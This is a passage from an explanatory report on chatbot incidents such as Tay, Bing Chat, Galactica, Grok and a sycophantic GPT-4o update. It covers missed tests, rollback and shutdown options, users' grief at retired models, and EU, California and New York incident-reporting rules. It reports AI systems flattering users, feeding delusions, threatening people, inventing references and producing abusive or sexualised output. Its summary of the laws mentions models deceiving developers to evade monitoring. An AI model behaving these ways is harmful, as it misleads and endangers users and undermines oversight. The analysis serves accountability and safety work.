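These judgements are estimates, and those marked "probably" also depend on somebody looking at the results. The evidence is strongest where a practice revealed the fault and the company failed to act, as with Luda's beta test and the complaint from India. It is weaker for tests that nobody ran. The figure of 29 sessions for Bing Chat, for example, is based on an assumed failure rate of 10%, because Microsoft has not published the real one. If only 2% of long sessions turned hostile, the company would have needed about 150 sessions.

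### Whether the companies could have known

A test for goblins is easy to design once the problem has been discovered. A fairer question is whether the check was already known when the company released its chatbot, and whether the company had the resources to run it without knowing what it would find.

Tay passes this test fairly clearly. Human moderators and limits on posting were ordinary tools in 2016, and the drawback would have been a slower bot. It is less fair to blame Microsoft for missing the command itself, since testers would have had thousands of equally plausible phrases to try.

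Even a small company like Scatter Lab could have tested 500 questions about minorities in about eight hours, at a minute per reply. It had also seen hateful replies in its beta test, so it knew what kind of question to ask. The consent problem was less obvious, since even experts disagreed about it, but a lawyer could have warned Scatter Lab that the purpose stated in its privacy policy was vague.

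Meta knew without hindsight that both of its 2022 models could produce falsehoods, but it had no measure of how often or how convincingly they did so. Checking the references in 29 Galactica articles, at an hour per article, would have taken one person less than a week. The lead author said the team was overstretched, but that does not show that it could not have made time for the check.

Microsoft had not fully envisioned people using Bing Chat for entertainment, but it knew from XiaoIce that people talk to chatbots for company, so it could have foreseen that the tests needed long conversations. The complaint from India is even stronger evidence, because Microsoft could have learned of the problem just by reading it.

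OpenAI could have adapted Anthropic's 2022 test for sycophancy, or built its own, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. A grader and 3,000 old messages would have been enough to find any kind of flattery that appeared in one reply out of 1,000, even though OpenAI did not yet have deployment simulation in the form it later published.

xAI already tested new models in several stages before connecting them to Grok, so it knew how to test an edited prompt. Software companies had used canary releases for more than a decade by then. With the image tool, the possibility of abuse was so obvious that testing would mainly have told xAI how often its safeguards failed.

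Of these faults, OpenAI had the best excuse for missing the goblins. Comparing word frequencies between versions is an old technique that takes little computation, but it produces a long list of differences. A program that tests 50,000 words at the 5% level will flag about 2,500 of them even if nothing has changed. If the program lists only words that have at least doubled in frequency and appear in hundreds of replies, a person can read the list in an afternoon. "Goblin" might have been on it, but before November 2025 the reader would have had little reason to think it mattered.

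## What each withdrawal undid, what it left and who could require it

When tests miss a fault and users find it, the company has to decide how much of the chatbot to withdraw. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to plan such decisions in advance. It sorts the possible measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, limits on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams were planning for catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody design a pathogen, and they left out models with downloadable weights. Their list still covers most of what companies did in the seven cases, including Microsoft's decision to reset Bing Chat sessions after a few turns.

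### The measures in order of reach

Deleting a post takes seconds and stops new readers from finding it on the company's account, but it does not change the bot. If Tay had still been posting 100 times a minute when Microsoft started deleting its worst tweets, staff could not have kept up. Deletion doesn't remove screenshots, and it destroys evidence, which is one reason outsiders cannot count Tay's offensive tweets.

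Editing a system prompt changes every new reply in the product that uses it within minutes, but leaves the model's underlying tendencies in place, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins did. A careless edit can also introduce a new fault for every user at once, as several of xAI's edits did.

A limit on turns takes effect as soon as the company switches it on, and users can see exactly what has changed. But it restricts only long sessions, and some of Bing Chat's worst replies had come within five turns.

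Switching off a feature, as xAI did with Grok's public replies in July 2025, stops everything that passes through it. This fails if users can reach the same function another way, as Virginia alleges they could with Grok's image tool.

A company or a government can close a service in one country, usually by blocking internet addresses there. This takes hours or days and affects everyone in the country except those who get round the block with software that makes them appear to be elsewhere.

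Reverting the model affects every user of the service and takes about a day. The restored model may still receive text that the faulty one wrote, because people return to old conversations and the service may have saved notes about its users. A user whose business plan ChatGPT praised on a Saturday in April 2025 could have continued the same conversation the following Wednesday, with the praise still in it. Reverting fails if the earlier version has the same fault, in which case O'Brien and colleagues suggest pulling one or more earlier versions from the market as well.

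Shutting a chatbot down takes minutes and cuts off everyone except people who have their own copy of the model, as many researchers did with Galactica. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several steps that "shutdown" can cover: removing a model from the market, cutting the power to its servers, and forbidding its return until independent reviewers approve. Microsoft took only the first step with Tay, which came back online by mistake a week later.

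Destroying the model and its data is the only measure that prevents the company from using them again. It is also the slowest, because plaintiffs may need the data as evidence, as they did in the lawsuit over Luda. It does not delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

Shutting a chatbot down is one of the broadest measures a company can take, and it is faster than reverting the model or designing a sensible turn limit. The company can therefore switch the bot off first and look for a narrower measure afterwards.

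### How long each company took

The times below run from the release of the version or feature at fault. Some are estimates from incomplete reports.

| Case | First public fault | First mitigation | Full withdrawal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | About 9 hours | Unknown | 16 hours | 7 days, briefly and by accident |
| Lee Luda | Unknown, at most 16 days | Unknown | 19 days | 22 months, with a new model |
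| BlenderBot 3 | Within 3 days | None known | None over the incident | Does not apply |
| Galactica | Within 2 days | None known before the closure | 2 days | Never, though the weights stayed available |
| Bing Chat preview | 5 days | 10 days | None over the incident | Microsoft began to relax the limits after 14 days |
| GPT-4o update | About a day | 3 days | 4 to 5 days | Never |
| Goblins, from GPT-5.1 | Within weeks | About 4 months | None over the habit | Does not apply |
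| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Within 13 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours, public replies only | Unknown |
| Grok's image tool | Within days | Unknown | None by xAI | Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, Indonesia after 22 |

The table makes Microsoft look slower with Bing Chat than with Tay, which is unfair to the later team because Tay's abuse was public and obvious, while most Bing Chat users never saw a hostile reply. But the table also leaves out Bing's long trial in India. The first known mitigation came twelve weeks after the complaint there, rather than the ten days counted in the table.

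Three of the four chatbots from 2016 to 2022 (Tay, Luda and Galactica) closed completely because of the incident. In the cases since then, the makers have withdrawn a version or a feature and kept the service running. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Tay and Galactica had been online too briefly for other businesses to build on them, and feared that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many products depended on it. The pattern fits their prediction, but it could also be because companies now have more ways to make a narrow repair, and closing ChatGPT over a flattering update would have been disproportionate.

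### What a rollback requires

A company can roll back only if it has kept an earlier version without the fault. Scatter Lab probably had no such version of Luda. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after launch, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but continued to offer it to programmers through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Organisations can also switch on some older models for a limited period, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. These arrangements are meant to give customers time to adapt, but they also keep old models in working order.

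The earlier model must also work with the current software. Suppose a company releases a new model together with a calendar tool and a new format for its notes about users. If the company then restores the old model, that model cannot use the calendar and misreads the notes. To avoid this, engineers have to keep the software compatible with both models until they trust the new one.

How fast engineers can roll back a model depends on how many spare servers they have. In a hypothetical case, a service has 1,000 servers and needs 950 at busy times. Engineers can take 50 out of use at once, let their conversations finish, load the old model and check it. If each batch takes an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours. If the service needs only 800 servers, engineers can change 200 at a time and finish in five hours. OpenAI has not said whether a shortage of servers was one reason its GPT-4o rollback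 took a day.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to write down who may decide on each measure, and who takes over when the top managers are unavailable. They describe the cord that any Toyota production line worker can pull to stop the line, and a similar system at Amazon that lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to let whoever is on night duty switch off its public replies. This would cause some unnecessary interruptions, but an hour without Grok's replies would do little harm. Preparation helped in at least one of the seven cases. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft's Kevin Scott credited it with reducing red tape when his company repaired Bing Chat.

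The person on duty will hesitate less if the company has set a criterion beforehand. In one example from *Deployment Corrections*, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the current model only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), also calls for set thresholds, supported by continuous logging and monitoring.

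One rude reply in a million does not justify an emergency meeting, so a stop rule based on rates, like those for canary releases, would work better for behavioural faults than one triggered by a single incident. None of the companies in the seven cases is known to have had a numerical threshold for the fault that occurred.

### What users lose

A withdrawal can stop a business's own software from working. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and write it into their contracts. Such a contract cannot provide a replacement for a chatbot that somebody regards as a friend.

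Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied this kind of loss in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for ChatGPT and the companion app Replika (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*), and compared the 30 days before and after each of two updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, ChatGPT introduced GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o. The researchers classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and looked for expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

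The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. More posts expressed sadness or anger about a loss, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

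De Freitas acknowledged that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit may be unusually heavy users. The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people, so a rise could come from many users becoming unhappy or from unhappy users posting more often. For example, if a forum has 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative, and an update adds 400 complaints and changes nothing else, the negative share rises to 38%, however many people wrote the complaints.

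The larger rise among Replika's users fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. It could also reflect the fact that Replika's users had no warning of the update, while OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 in advance. The study compared only two updates, so it cannot separate these explanations.

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also examined online communities of people with AI companions. It found that people's reactions depended on how human they took the chatbot to be, whom they held responsible and whether the ending seemed final. It also reports that no platform has deliberately designed how such a relationship should end. A company could at least announce the date, explain what will change and let users save their conversations.

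### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in early August 2025, it cut off most users' access to the old model, and thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* (2026) reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of their posts and found people grieving as they might for a dead friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

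On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". In the meantime it had given newer models more adjustable personalities. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

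The 0.1% figure understates the loss. Most people did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not have chosen GPT-4o, which lowers the percentage whether or not they still wanted it. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 would be half a million people. In February, OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and kept it in the API.

GPT-4o was also the model behind the flattering update of April 2025. The mental health crises and deaths that Hill and Valentino-DeVries documented suggest that leaving such a model in use can itself do harm. The people who would grieve most over losing a warm, agreeable chatbot may also be those it endangers most. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' posts than in those of comparison groups.

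No study has measured the harm of keeping a faulty model and the harm of withdrawing it on the same scale. An angry post is far less serious than a suicide, but the posts are much more common, and some came from people who mentioned suicide. If a model is feeding delusions, the company should withdraw it even though some users will grieve, and use the notice period and the replacement to soften the loss. If the fault is mild, such as a fondness for goblins, months of notice do little damage.

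Users can grow more attached to a model over time, which is another reason to withdraw a faulty version early. The flattering update was in general use for a few days, and its removal caused no known widespread grief. By August, however, people had been talking to versions of GPT-4o for 15 months.

### The Italian orders and data protection law

Luka removed erotic roleplay from its Replika app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about the risks to minors. One national regulator had in effect changed the product for everybody, including adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced the update as a romantic rejection. In 2025, after a long investigation, Italy fined Luka €5 million, and in September 2026 Boles reported that Italy still banned the app.

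In spring 2023, the same authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later. The block affected only Italy, whereas Luka had changed the app itself.

The Italian authority, like the South Korean commission that penalised Scatter Lab, enforces rules about personal data, so neither order depended on a law about AI. It could act quickly because a chatbot cannot run without processing what its users type. Data law is therefore a powerful tool against almost any chatbot, but it is not aimed at behavioural faults, as the decision on Luda showed.

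### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act deals with such faults more directly. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission's draft guidance counts "unexpected behaviors" among possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Most of the seven cases would therefore qualify as incidents or malfunctions, but they would be serious incidents only if they led to one of the listed outcomes.

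The general duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers up to 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, 10 if somebody has died, and two for a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure. They must then investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that rolls back a model should therefore keep the faulty version, with its instructions and logs. xAI would have needed to do this for anyone to check its account of what happened in July 2025.

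An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, and the EU's rules for the main group of high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the EU postponed these rules by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

A separate duty matters more for large chatbots. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines, which run from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. The company must analyse the cause and include any related near misses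 it has noticed. Companies that sign the code must also follow media reports and give users a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Microsoft lacked an effective channel of this kind when the user in India complained about Sydney.

The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Its enforcement powers include recalling models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

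An amendment published in July 2026 made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that are built on their provider's own model or are part of a very large online platform. ChatGPT meets the first condition, and Grok on X meets both. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Office may inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system, order the company to keep data, and restrict, withdraw or recall the system. A company that disobeys can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover, or up to €5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion.

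The Office may also make a company's promises legally binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. Indonesia had no comparable guarantee when it restored access to Grok on the basis of a letter, although it could threaten another block.

These powers are better suited to persistent faults than to sudden ones. If a national authority suspects a violation, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and it must send its preliminary findings before it finds a company in violation. Tay, Galactica and the GPT-4o update would all have been withdrawn by then. The Office also needs a violation before it can act, and the Act does not require ordinary chatbots to be polite or candid.

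Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from offering a system in the EU that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in explicit sexual activities, without their consent. The ban also covers material showing the sexual abuse of children. It applies even if the company never intended such use, provided the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Grok's image tool, as it worked around the turn of the year, would probably have violated the ban. Pictures of adults in bikinis are a harder case, because they may not show the body parts the ban mentions.

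### What California and New York can require

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

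The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

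A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The 72 hours start once a developer has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay the report by putting off a formal decision. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York State Senate's *S.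 8828* allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Both laws also require developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. OpenAI's GPT-4o update might have counted as a substantial modification if the model was above the size threshold. But large developers have to summarise only their assessments of catastrophic risk, so the report would not have had to mention sycophancy. Neither law lets officials order a company to withdraw a chatbot because it behaves badly.

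California and New York both exempt the incident reports from their open-records laws, so the public will learn little from the reports themselves. Each state will publish an anonymised summary every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

### The seven incidents under these definitions

None of the seven incidents would clearly have been reportable in California or New York. The models of 2016 to 2022 were far too small, but the main obstacle is that an incident must fit one of the four reportable kinds. Someone changed Grok's prompt without permission in May 2025, but the change did not alter the model's weights and injured nobody. Bing Chat threatened people but could not carry out its threats. Grok's millions of sexualised images did great harm but did not fit any of the four kinds.

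The deaths connected with ChatGPT come closest. Someone could argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model that behaved in a way the company's own rules discouraged. Neither law defines "loss of control", but the phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes its developer's restrictions than one that flatters users because of its training.

The European definition is broader and would probably include two of the cases, ignoring when the rules took effect and which systems they cover. Luda sent people's private information to strangers, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Grok's intimate images violated people's privacy, and some appeared to show children. It is less certain that the reporting duty would have covered Grok's image tool, because the duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models and an image generator may not be one.

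The April GPT-4o update may be a third case. Serious harm to mental health counts even if the system caused it only indirectly, but most of the known crises probably involved other versions. OpenAI would have had a stronger duty to report the pattern across all those versions than to report that update alone.

The answer for Tay and for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 would depend on whether the abuse breached a specific EU obligation, such as a rule against discrimination or illegal content. BlenderBot 3's remarks, Galactica's invented references and Bing's insults would probably not qualify, because nobody has documented serious harm from them, and talk of goblins clearly would not.

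Even where a company had to report an incident, the report could have come after it ended. Under a 15-day limit, Microsoft could have reported Tay two weeks after switching it off, and OpenAI could have reported its update ten days after the rollback. Such a report can still help a regulator recognise the same fault in another company's product. To stop an incident as short as Tay's, which lasted 16 hours, somebody inside the company has to notice it and be allowed to switch the bot off.
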